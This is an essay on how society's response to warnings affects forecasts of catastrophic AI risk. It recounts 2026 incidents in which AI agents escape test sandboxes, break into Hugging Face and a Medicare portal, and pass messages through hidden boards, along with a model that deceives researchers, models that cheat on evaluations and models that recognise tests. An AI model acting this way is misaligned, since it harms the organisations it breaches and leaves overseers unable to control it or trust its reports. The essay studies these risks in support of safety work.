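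Carlsmith replies that by default he expects "years of work" with systems advanced enough to provide useful evidence about the real problem. He expects researchers to learn from a series of systems, with increasingly useful help from AI, rather than build one extremely advanced system and then have to pause everything while they make it safe. He also expects them to release each system in limited settings where they can withdraw it if something goes wrong, and he expects long delays between building a system and using it widely, as happened with electricity and self-driving cars. He attributes these delays mostly to regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology, so the extra time he expects doesn't depend on developers being especially responsible.

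They also disagree about whether a useful warning would come during the window. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. AI developers might pass through the range between those two capabilities in a weekend, so he expects trillion-dollar warning shots to be rare. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his probability of disempowerment to reflect this argument.

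Soares doubts that society would use a warning well, partly because of the coronavirus. He describes it as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicts that it won't lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but he thinks people would react very differently to an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control. He can readily imagine research bans, and countries threatening to bomb one another's largest computing clusters. According to Rob Bensinger's summary of his replies, Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought it unlikely to happen because so few systems would be both dangerous enough to do that and weak enough to stop. So for a disaster of that size, they disagree less about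 r than about whether society would get the chance to respond.

According to Bensinger's summary, Soares thinks that AI tools may determine whether the final period lasts three months or three years, but that this affects our chances much less than how well prepared we are when it begins. With the invented response figures used earlier, however, the length of the window matters a great deal. If the window has a fixed length, the lag is two years and r is 0.5 a year, a three-month window leaves no chance of success. A three-year window leaves one year after the lag, and the chance that a response arrives in that year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

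Soares would be right if the fixed lag were longer than three years, because then society would fail in either window. He would also be right if earlier preparation had made the lag so short that society would succeed in either. His other answers suggest he has the long lag in mind. He said he would give much better odds if artificial general intelligence arrived after 2070, and he expects most of the hope of survival to come from having more time than he predicts. For him, an effective response mainly means knowing how to align these systems, which may take decades of research. Carlsmith also counts switching systems off and restricting their use, which people can do much sooner. Two forecasters could therefore agree about c and still disagree about the response term because they count different things as a response.

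In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environments and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and describes how researchers used it to study the misbehaviour and improve monitoring. This supports Carlsmith's expectation that developers would get useful evidence before any disaster. It is much weaker evidence about how long the window Soares worries about would last, because that window begins with systems that could overpower humanity, and breaking into a company's servers falls far short of that.

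### Four parts of the response lag

It is easier to estimate a response lag after dividing it into four parts:

- detection, until someone recognises the dangerous behaviour;
- disclosure, until the people who could act on it find out;
- decision, until they choose what to do;
- effect, until their choice lowers the danger.

If the hazard rate is constant, a week saved in any part of the response lowers the risk by the same amount. But different people control different parts. A company can speed up detection by monitoring its own systems more closely, while only a legislature can pass a law faster.

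Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the 2026 record includes a breach in Australia. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. A third case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release. The table gives the dates or durations for each part.

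| Case in 2026 | Detection | Disclosure | First decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | At most 54 days, by OpenAI | At least 29 more days, to Services Australia | Agency began repairs within 4 days of the email | Agency strengthened its security; national AI law planned for 2027 |
| Hugging Face servers, 11 July | 8 days, by OpenAI | 2 more days, to the public | Same day as detection | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July |
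| GPT-6.1 Astra | During internal testing | Confirmed on 28 September | Before the planned October release | No public release |

The Medicare dates come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It could do this two months later only because it still had the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep the information investigators would need, which may include activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used.

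The eight days for Hugging Face look short because they are counted from the break-in on 11 July, but the behaviour behind it began much earlier. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, 68 days before the security alert of 19 July. An internal team noticed some of this messaging, and some unauthorised internet access, in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. When measuring response lag, therefore, detection should not be treated as complete once one employee sees something odd. Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the intrusion publicly on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert.

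OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, a day after its investigators made the connection. It emailed Services Australia about the Medicare breach on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the breach and 83 days after it happened. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the country's national cyber security officials nine days after the email.

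Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported Anthony Albanese's anger at the delay. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that government agencies had good procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but that these did not fit this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider the wider policy implications early on. The review recommends that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a set time, which would shorten the 29 days but not the nine.

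Disclosure also depends on how a company classifies an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. The activity later stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and outside researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the incident. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident but considered the wiki a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already reported.

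If the researchers' inference is right, OpenAI stopped the wiki activity before the public or governments knew about it. That may have been a good response to those particular agents, but it was a poor start to any wider response, because governments can't react to a warning shot they haven't heard about. Forecasters should therefore say whose response lag they are estimating.

OpenAI itself made the fastest decisions. It began stopping the evaluations on the day of the Hugging Face alert. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had taken actions outside its assigned tasks. The cancellation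 fits Garfinkel's point about recalls, and OpenAI didn't even have to take the product back from anyone. But the Hugging Face agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so keeping a model from the public does not remove the danger it poses inside the company.

The US government moved more slowly. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency sent them subpoenas on 14 October, twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The demands help the agency gather evidence before possible litigation, so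 any effect on the danger would come later.

A federal decision from the week before could affect response lags more directly. Curi reported that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force had announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and remedy them. If companies comply, disclosure to the US government should take days at most. The rule does not shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident, which accounted for up to 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case.

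The date a response takes effect is the hardest to establish, because announcing new safeguards does not in itself reduce the danger. OpenAI's first repair in July is an example. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over the outage, and its security team blocked one of the agents' routes to greater access and removed exposed credentials. Rebuilding the affected system also wiped the agents' message board. The evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and regained access to the internet, and three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. A forecaster who treated the first repair as the date of effect would have recorded a successful response just before the most serious part of the incident.

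OpenAI took broader measures after 19 July, including isolating the research model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and delaying some training runs. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, it apologised for the Australian incidents and set out stronger safeguards. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that the company's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October about new measures to prevent a repeat. These dates show when OpenAI acted or made promises. Establishing when the danger fell would require evidence that similar agents now misbehave less often, or that the company catches them sooner.

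Laws take longer. Information Age reports that the Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, more than six months after the breach. Once introduced, legislation can take years to have any effect. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force three years and three months later, in August 2024. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models did not begin to apply until August 2025. The Act was not a response to a single incident, and legislators might work much faster in an emergency. Still, a forecaster who expects a new law to remove the danger within a few months should explain why that law would take effect so much faster.

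None of the 2026 incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they can't supply a value for r. They show how companies and governments handle trouble they can contain, some of it embarrassing to the company that has to report it. People might react much faster if they believed their lives were at stake. They might also react more slowly, because a system capable of causing a catastrophe could be better at hiding what it was doing, or because the necessary measures would cost far more than stopping an evaluation. The table also makes detection look quicker than it is, because it omits incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which have already lasted longer than it would suggest.

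The dates are more useful for testing an optimistic assumption about the fixed lag. Suppose only a government can respond effectively, and it can do nothing until the company tells it what happened. In the Medicare case, that took 83 days. If the catastrophe would take three years on average without a response, the chance that it comes within those 83 days, before the government can start to respond, is about 7%. If it would take three months on average, the chance is about 60%.

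## Allowing for responses that change the danger they answer

The race formula treats a response as all or nothing, but many real responses fall in between. New rules might halve the danger, or drive the riskiest work abroad. An alarming accident in one country might persuade a rival to speed up. Each of these changes the chance of a catastrophe next year, and so changes how much danger society will have to respond to.

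### Incidents, action and later danger

When dangerous AI systems cause incidents, people act, and their actions change how dangerous the next systems are. Those systems then cause more incidents or fewer, and people tighten or relax their precautions in response. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and steals from a bank. Regulators make developers isolate their agents, two years pass without another theft, and the regulators start granting exemptions. To estimate the danger in the following year, a forecaster has to trace how each of these changes led to the next.

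A forecaster who fixes each year's probability from today's conditions leaves out how people's actions change the danger. The estimate can still include incidents and public alarm, but nothing people do in response changes the probabilities for later years.

A two-year example with invented figures shows roughly how large the error is. The risk of catastrophe is 10% in the first year and, if nothing changes, 30% in the second, because the systems are more capable by then. Smaller incidents also occur in the first year and may lead people to act. The last three columns give the probability of each outcome under three assumptions about society, if there was no catastrophe in the first year.

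| After the first year's incidents | Second-year risk | Nobody responds | Action may help | Action may help or backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 30% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Restrictions work | 10% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| A race begins | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Average second-year risk | | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| Catastrophe within two years | | 37% | 26% | 32% |

The 37% estimate assumes that society doesn't respond. Society gets through the first year with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7, so the probability of getting through both is 0.63. If there is a 60% chance that the early incidents lead to restrictions that work, the average risk in the second year falls to 18%, and the total risk over both years is 1 − 0.9 × 0.82, or 26%. If restrictions are less likely to work and action might also start a race, the total is 32%.

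A single number for the second year still gives the right total, as long as it is 18% or 24% rather than the 30% that would apply if nobody reacted.

Carlsmith describes a race in which a developer that fears losing its lead spends less time on safety, its competitors do the same to keep up, and this puts more pressure on the first developer. He also expects developers who invest less in alignment to advance faster, which could leave the least careful developers with the most powerful systems. A rule that only careful developers obey might therefore increase the danger. But Carlsmith warns against assuming that competition always works this way. Drug companies compete to be first, yet regulation, legal liability and market forces seem to have kept them from racing to the bottom on safety.

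The 60% chance of action also doesn't show whether people are more likely to act when the danger is greater. Suppose the second-year risk without action is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, which still averages 30%. More dangerous systems probably cause more incidents, so people might act in 90% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the milder ones, which averages 60%. If action cuts the 50% risk to 10% and makes no difference to the milder cases, the average second-year risk is 12%. The two-year total is then 21% instead of 26%, because people act mostly in the cases where action reduces the risk. If the most dangerous systems are instead the best at avoiding visible incidents, and people act in 30% of the dangerous cases and 90% of the milder ones, the total rises to 32%.

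### Estimates that change what they estimate

People can also react to a forecast. If a government reads that catastrophe has a 50% chance and spends heavily on preventing it, the risk may no longer be 50%, even if it would have been 50% without the forecast.

Social scientists have long known about this problem. The sociologist Robert Merton gave an example in 1936. Karl Marx had predicted that workers would become steadily poorer, and socialists who spread the prediction helped to organise the labour movement, which slowed or prevented what Marx had predicted. Merton later contrasted such self-defeating predictions with self-fulfilling ones, such as a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which makes depositors withdraw their money until it does.

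A forecaster who knows how readers will react can sometimes allow for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk would be 50% if nobody published an estimate, and that publishing a probability p leads people to cut the risk by a fraction 0.8p. The actual risk is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8p). Publishing 50% cuts the risk by 40%, to 30%. But if the forecaster publishes 30%, people make less effort, and the risk is 38%. The published figure is correct only if it equals the risk that remains after people have read it:

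p = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8p)

Collecting the terms gives 1.4p = 0.5, so p is about 36%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because putting 36% into the rule gives 36% back. A forecaster who started at 50% and kept correcting the estimate would publish 30%, 38%, 35% and then 36%.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it, provided that their reaction varies continuously with the prediction. But governments often react in steps. Suppose a government does nothing about estimates below 40%, which leaves the risk at 50%, but passes an emergency law at 40% or above, which cuts the risk to 10%. No single published estimate can then be correct, because any figure of 40% or more makes the risk 10%, and any lower figure leaves it at 50%. The forecaster can still publish two conditional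 estimates, 50% without the law and 10% with it.

Computer scientists study a similar problem in machine learning. A navigation app that predicts traffic also changes it by sending drivers onto other roads. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. They show that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if, among other conditions, the predictions affect the data weakly enough. The invented rule above meets a simple version of this condition, because each extra point in the published estimate changes the risk by only 0.4 points.

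An inaccurate estimate may do more good than an accurate one. Under the same rule, publishing 100% would cut the risk to 10%, while publishing the correct 36% leaves it at 36%. Someone who cares mainly about preventing the catastrophe therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least until readers notice and stop believing the estimates. But a frightening estimate might do harm by convincing a government that it must build the technology before its rivals do. If publishing p raised the risk by a fraction 0.4p, the fixed point would be about 63%.

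Forecasters should state whether their estimate includes people's reactions to it. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London did something close to this in March 2020, when they projected about 2.2 million COVID-19 deaths in the United States if nobody imposed controls or changed their behaviour, a condition they called unlikely. People did change their behaviour, partly in response to projections like this one, so the much lower death toll of the following months doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

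Carlsmith's report is less clear on this point. When Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested working out how much of the risk people could still affect, Carlsmith replied that his aim was "just to assess the absolute risk level". An absolute level should include everything people will do, including what they do because they read the report. One report probably changes the risk very little, so a forecaster can ignore the effect. An official estimate from a government institute might change it much more. Reactions to older estimates are easier to handle, since today's laws and safety teams already reflect them.

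### Two readings of the same history

How far the total falls below 37% depends on what societies do when a new technology frightens them. The people who debated Carlsmith's report disagree about this, even though they draw on much of the same recent history.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that societies are far too cautious about new technology, citing nuclear energy, biotechnology and vaccine regulation. Authorities suspended the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a more contagious variant was spreading. In 2020, no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although he thought these could have brought vaccination forward by six months or more. He expected the same caution to make people take "extraordinary steps" to shut down AI systems that started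 going wrong.

The vaccine example is also relevant to the fear of a race. A country that had vaccinated its people six months early would have gained a large advantage over others, but no country tried. Aschenbrenner concluded that competition does not reliably make governments reckless.

Carlsmith agreed that this caution was helpful to keep in mind, but answered that gain-of-function research on pathogens seems to be evidence against it. He also doubted that willingness to act would be enough. Aschenbrenner had suggested that the US Navy could intercept shipments of computer chips and that missiles could destroy a rogue system's data centres. Carlsmith replied that running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it, and that the system might hide its infrastructure. He added that officials might not be confident enough that anything was wrong, or might find intervention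 too damaging politically.

Soares reads the record the opposite way. He expects society to squander its warnings about AI, as he thinks it squandered the coronavirus pandemic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he compares AI with gain-of-function research, which the world has not banned even though only a handful of academics defend it and its benefits are doubtful. AI brings large, visible benefits, and very rich companies want to continue developing it. He also expects developers to blame a failure on the system being too stupid, which is an argument for building a cleverer one. In one of his scenarios, developers find a system drawing up plans to kill everyone and simply retrain it until the plans no longer appear.

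Carlsmith replies that the leaders of an AI company who saw such plans would be much more alarmed than that, though he is less sure about subtler signs of trouble. He points out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked strong reactions despite being far smaller disasters than the pandemic. He adds that some of what Soares calls incompetence could help, because people are suspicious of strange technology and react fiercely to small accidents, such as those involving self-driving cars.

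But Carlsmith doesn't share Aschenbrenner's confidence either, and his main example is again climate change. He attributes the failure to solve it partly to incentives, since people who emit carbon dioxide suffer very little of the resulting harm. A company deploying a risky AI system might be in a similar position if most of the harm would fall on others. He grants that a large enough AI failure could quickly hurt the people who caused it. But each decision to deploy might add only a little to the total risk, so a decision-maker who feared the outcome could still go ahead.

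The examples conflict less than they seem to. In most of Aschenbrenner's cases, a regulator could stop a product by withholding permission, and would have been blamed if it had hurt people. Limiting climate change requires thousands of companies and nearly every government to give up something they want. AI could resemble either, depending on the response. One company can hold back one model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a licensing law would let a regulator do the same. A worldwide limit on training would be much more like climate policy.

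A strong reaction can also be the wrong one. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power after accidents was plausibly harmful overall. Someone could accept all of Aschenbrenner's examples and still agree with Harms that governments would shut down civilian AI research and pay for state projects instead.

This disagreement matters less than one might expect in the two-year example. The total risk would be 19% if restrictions were certain to work, because they come too late for the first year and leave a 10% risk in the second. It would be 37% if nobody ever responded and 46% if a race were certain. The no-response estimate is roughly right for someone as pessimistic as Soares, unless they also expect a race. For someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view, it would be too high by nearly half if allowing for restrictions gave a total of around 25%, and by more if they expected restrictions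 always to work.

### What happened when other fields added the loop

Climate scientists and epidemiologists have compared models that include people's reactions with models that leave them out.

*Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (Beckage and colleagues, 2018) joined an existing climate model to a model of public behaviour. In the combined model, higher temperatures cause more extreme weather, which people notice, remember for a while and then begin to forget. While they remember, they may change how much carbon dioxide they emit, depending on what they think others approve of and how easily they can change. The new emissions determine the next temperatures. The researchers ran the model 766,656 times, each with a different combination of assumptions about behaviour.

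Without the behavioural loop, the climate model projected 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. With it, the results ranged from 3.4 to 6.2 °C and again averaged 4.9 °C. Leaving out the loop therefore did not change the average, but it hid a 2.8 °C range, not much smaller than the 3.5 °C range from uncertainty about the physical climate. The hottest results came mostly from runs in which people could easily change their emissions but social norms favoured emitting more, so the ability to change increased warming.

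The matching averages are weak evidence that reactions to climate change will cancel out, because the average counts every combination of assumptions equally, however unlikely. The wider range matters more for catastrophe estimates. If some disaster happened only above 5.5 °C, it would occur in some runs of the model with the loop but in none without it. A forecaster estimating the chance of crossing a threshold can therefore be badly wrong even when the average is right.

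The kind of change people made mattered, as well as how strongly they reacted. When they made only changes that are easy to reverse, such as driving less, warming stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 °C. Lasting changes, such as insulating homes or rewriting regulations, produced almost the whole range of warming. The AI equivalent of driving less might be a company pausing its evaluations for a month. A forecaster who expects an accident to cause great alarm should still ask which changes will remain after people have forgotten the accident.

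A later model gave a clearer direction. In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) included climate policy in a feedback loop, so that public opinion affects policy, and policy affects emissions, technology costs and later opinion. They used data on public opinion and carbon prices in nine wealthy countries from 2013 to 2020, and on the effect of Sweden's carbon price, to give more weight to realistic assumptions, then ran the model 100,000 times.

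The runs fell into five groups, whose average warming in 2100 ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 °C. The largest group, with 48% of the runs, averaged 2.3 °C. The comparison scenario, with no climate policy, reached 3.9 °C, and 98% of the runs were more than half a degree below that. Here, leaving out society's response made the projection too high. Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison, since a future with no climate policy was never likely. The two studies are not independent, because Beckage and two of his co-authors worked on both.

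Moore and colleagues also modelled how one response affects the next. A new policy can create businesses that lobby for more of it, as happened with wind energy in Texas, or it can provoke established companies into fighting further change. People's sense of normal weather can also shift. If they compare the weather only with the last eight years, an ordinary cold spell can look like evidence against warming. In UC Davis' statement about the study, *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, Moore said that small changes in factors such as political responsiveness can sometimes "trigger a cascade of feedbacks". For AI, this suggests that the first serious law may matter more for the companies and agencies it creates than for its immediate effect on the danger.

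Neither climate study could compare its projections for 2100 with what happened, but the COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much better test. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths in the United States from 61 models. The forecasts covered 57 locations, were made one to twenty weeks ahead, and dated from April 2020 to March 2021. They found only one model that made restrictions depend on its own projected deaths, by imposing them when daily deaths in a place passed eight per million.

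They then built a simple model in which transmission falls as people become more afraid of dying and rises again as the fear fades. They removed one feature at a time and compared the forecasts with actual deaths, making 46,116 comparisons for each version. The full version did better than the median forecast of all the models combined, which is usually hard to beat. Without the feedback between fear and transmission, it did clearly worse than that median and worse than most of the individual models. The researchers built their model after the events, so hindsight may have helped it, but that is less likely to explain why removing this one feature made the forecasts so much worse.

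The loop may also explain why a very crude method, assuming that future deaths would stay at their latest level, beat many of the models. When deaths rise, people take precautions until the epidemic stops growing, and when deaths fall, they relax until it stops shrinking, so deaths often stay fairly level for some weeks. A forecaster who extends the current trend in AI incidents may make a similar mistake if companies and governments tighten controls whenever incidents increase.

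Rahmandad and colleagues measured only the size of the errors, so their results don't show whether leaving out behaviour made forecasts too high or too low. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) studied the direction by fitting models with and without behavioural change to deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. In all 20 places, the model without behavioural change gave a higher estimate of the share of the population that would eventually be infected, with a median difference of about three percentage points.

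The same model also underestimated how contagious the virus was. In all 20 places, it gave a lower basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. Because the model left out the precautions people were already taking during much of the period, it attributed the slower spread to the virus itself. Nobody knew the true values for the 20 places, so the researchers repeated the test on simulated epidemics whose true values they had chosen, and found both errors again.

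Leaving out behaviour can therefore make a forecaster underestimate a danger and overestimate the harm it will do. This could easily happen with AI. If few agents have caused serious harm because companies watch them closely, a forecaster who judges them by their record will think them safer than they are. The forecaster's estimate of future harm would be too low if companies later watched the agents less, for example because the good record had reassured everyone.

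The overestimate of infections depends partly on the researchers' models, in which fear can only reduce transmission. Actual forecasts were more mixed. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, a comparison of published forecasts, found that many models were unbiased or predicted too few deaths. Others substantially overestimated transmission, which the comparison attributes to people and governments reacting before exponential growth could continue for long.

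Evidence from other fields supports including the feedback between danger and response more strongly than it supports lowering every estimate. Omitting reactions made projections too high where the reactions mostly reduced the danger, as in the later climate model and the epidemic models. In the first climate model, where reactions could increase or reduce the danger, including them did not change the average.

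AI differs from both fields in ways that make even this lesson uncertain. In an epidemic, the deaths that researchers want to forecast also frighten people into taking precautions, which helps to prevent further deaths. A country that reacts badly to one wave can do better in the next. Permanent disempowerment happens once and nobody can learn from it afterwards, so any useful reaction has to come from smaller incidents beforehand. These may be too few, or too unlike the final danger, to prompt the right action. A capable AI system might also plan around the people trying to contain it, which a virus can't do.

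The order of events therefore matters much more than it does in an epidemic. Suppose the two yearly risks in the invented example are swapped, so that the risk is 30% in the first year and 10% in the second. The no-response estimate is still 37%. But if people again have a 60% chance of acting after the first year, and action again removes two thirds of the second year's risk, the total falls only to 34%, compared with 26% before. The reduction is smaller because most of the danger now comes before anyone has an incident to learn from.

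## Asking how response changes as AI becomes more capable

People can learn from an incident only if they can still stop the system that caused it, and that depends on what the system can do. A company can shut down an agent that is slightly better than its own staff at finding security flaws, but it may be unable to shut down one that plans better than every government. A single probability for society's response to both kinds of system therefore depends on how likely each kind is.

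Carlsmith points out that a system can be better than humans without being arbitrarily capable, and that misaligned systems might have many different levels of capability within that range. How far such a system gets also depends on the people and defences opposing it, which will have changed by the time it exists.

### An average over levels of capability

The table shows how much the average can move. All its figures are invented.

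| Capability of the dangerous systems | Chance that society fails | Weight in a mostly weak mix | Weight in a stronger mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| High | 95% | 10% | 40% |
| Average chance of failure | | 24% | 51% |

The response term more than doubles between the two mixes, even though society's ability to handle each kind of system is the same in both. A forecaster who imagines a moderately capable system and estimates 30% overestimates the term by six percentage points for the weaker mix and underestimates it by 21 for the stronger one.

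Conditioning on the earlier premises of a decomposition also changes the mix of capability levels. Suppose that low, middle and high capability give a 10, 50 and 90% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. Under the weaker mix, the damage has a 34% chance of happening. If it happens, the chance that the systems responsible are highly capable rises from 10% to 26%, and the chance that society then fails rises from 24% to 44%. The damage is evidence that the AI is more capable, so a probability of failure estimated for dangerous AI in general is too low for a premise that comes after the damage.

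Soares makes a general version of this point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If the world has already passed the first few stages of an argument for catastrophe, he says, some underlying force has probably pushed it through them, and that force also makes the later stages more likely. Carlsmith answers that a good formulation makes such forces explicit as separate premises. Capability is an obvious candidate for such a premise. A forecaster who finds it hard to judge a single response term could judge three, as in the table, and then argue separately about the weights.

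### Warnings that fade

The table reflects an assumption that society does worse against more capable systems. One reason to expect this is that such systems may give less warning. Carlsmith argues that a more capable system will better understand what behaviour people are looking for and better predict which attempts to gain power they would catch. Incidents could therefore become rarer even if nobody has solved the underlying problem. People might conclude that their fixes had worked, or that the early trouble came from systems that weren't clever enough.

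He adds in a footnote that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, or might never come. The understanding a system needs to see why money and computing power are useful may be much the same as what it needs to avoid getting caught. A system with long-term goals might also conceal them for years after deployment, behaving well until something else weakened society enough to make seizing power worth the risk.

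The next table uses invented figures to show how fading warnings could change an estimate. Each figure is the chance that an effective response comes in that year if none has come before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | No response after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance stays the same | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| Warnings fade | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 48% |
| Alarm builds up | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 12% |

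The chance in the first year is the same in all three rows. A forecaster who estimates it correctly and assumes it will stay constant gets 24%. That is half the correct figure if warnings fade, and double the correct figure if each incident makes the next response easier.

Fading warnings also make a quiet period weaker evidence that a problem has been fixed. Suppose there is an even chance that developers have fixed a problem, and that a year without visible incidents is 90% likely if they have. If they haven't, such a year is 20% likely with weak systems and 80% likely with capable ones. A quiet year would then raise the chance that the problem is fixed from 50% to 82% with weak systems, but only to 53% with capable ones.

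This matters for responses that are meant to be temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers when countries could safely relax a joint limit on AI development, and treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence that it is safe to do so. Even if systems behave well under the limit, more powerful systems built without it may not. Incident counts are also a poor guide for other reasons. The paper cites a database with 370 AI incidents for 2025 and attributes 211 to malicious actors, so most of the count concerns what people did with AI. Someone who wanted to keep the limit in place could also cause incidents on purpose.

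Recent research supports part of Carlsmith's argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models can now tell a test from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

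A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether theirs did. The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers in 2025 trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that a model can do so but not that models often learn to without such training. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test might also behave better because it is being watched, or worse because a simulation has no real consequences. If it behaves worse, test results would exaggerate the danger.

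The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a different kind of misbehaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed sometimes broke the rules of a cybersecurity test to get the answer. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. More capable models did not cheat noticeably more or less often than others.

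That result is evidence against the idea that visible misbehaviour disappears as models improve. It isn't conclusive, because AISI could count only the attempts its monitoring caught. If more capable models cheated more often but hid it better, the count might stay just as flat. AISI expects that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect.

People can also look for warnings instead of waiting for them. Carlsmith expects researchers to put a lot of effort into provoking misbehaviour in weak systems under controlled conditions, and they have had some success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempts at self-preservation and blackmail among the possible early warnings from controlled experiments. Such experiments will become less informative if models learn to recognise them, but people may notice that too. *Evaluation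 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A regulator could treat such a refusal as a warning. Whether warnings fade therefore depends partly on whether institutions react to losing evidence or only to disasters.

### The gap between frightening and unstoppable

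Even a system that hides nothing might not give a useful warning. A disaster it caused would provoke a worldwide response only if the system were capable enough to frighten governments but not to defeat them.

In Aschenbrenner's account of how such a warning might save us, an AI system does something especially scary, people manage to shut it down, and governments impose a moratorium on similar systems while researchers use narrower AI to solve alignment. Carlsmith replied that a global moratorium would be a lot to ask of governments, since the industry is profitable and a source of national power. A system that could scare governments into one and still fail to take over might occupy only a "narrow band" of capability.

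Soares expects developers to pass through that band very quickly because he thinks power does not grow in proportion to ability. Someone who gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not get 90% of its effects. He also expects he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If AI crosses a threshold like that, a small improvement could turn a system that can't do much harm into one that nobody can stop.

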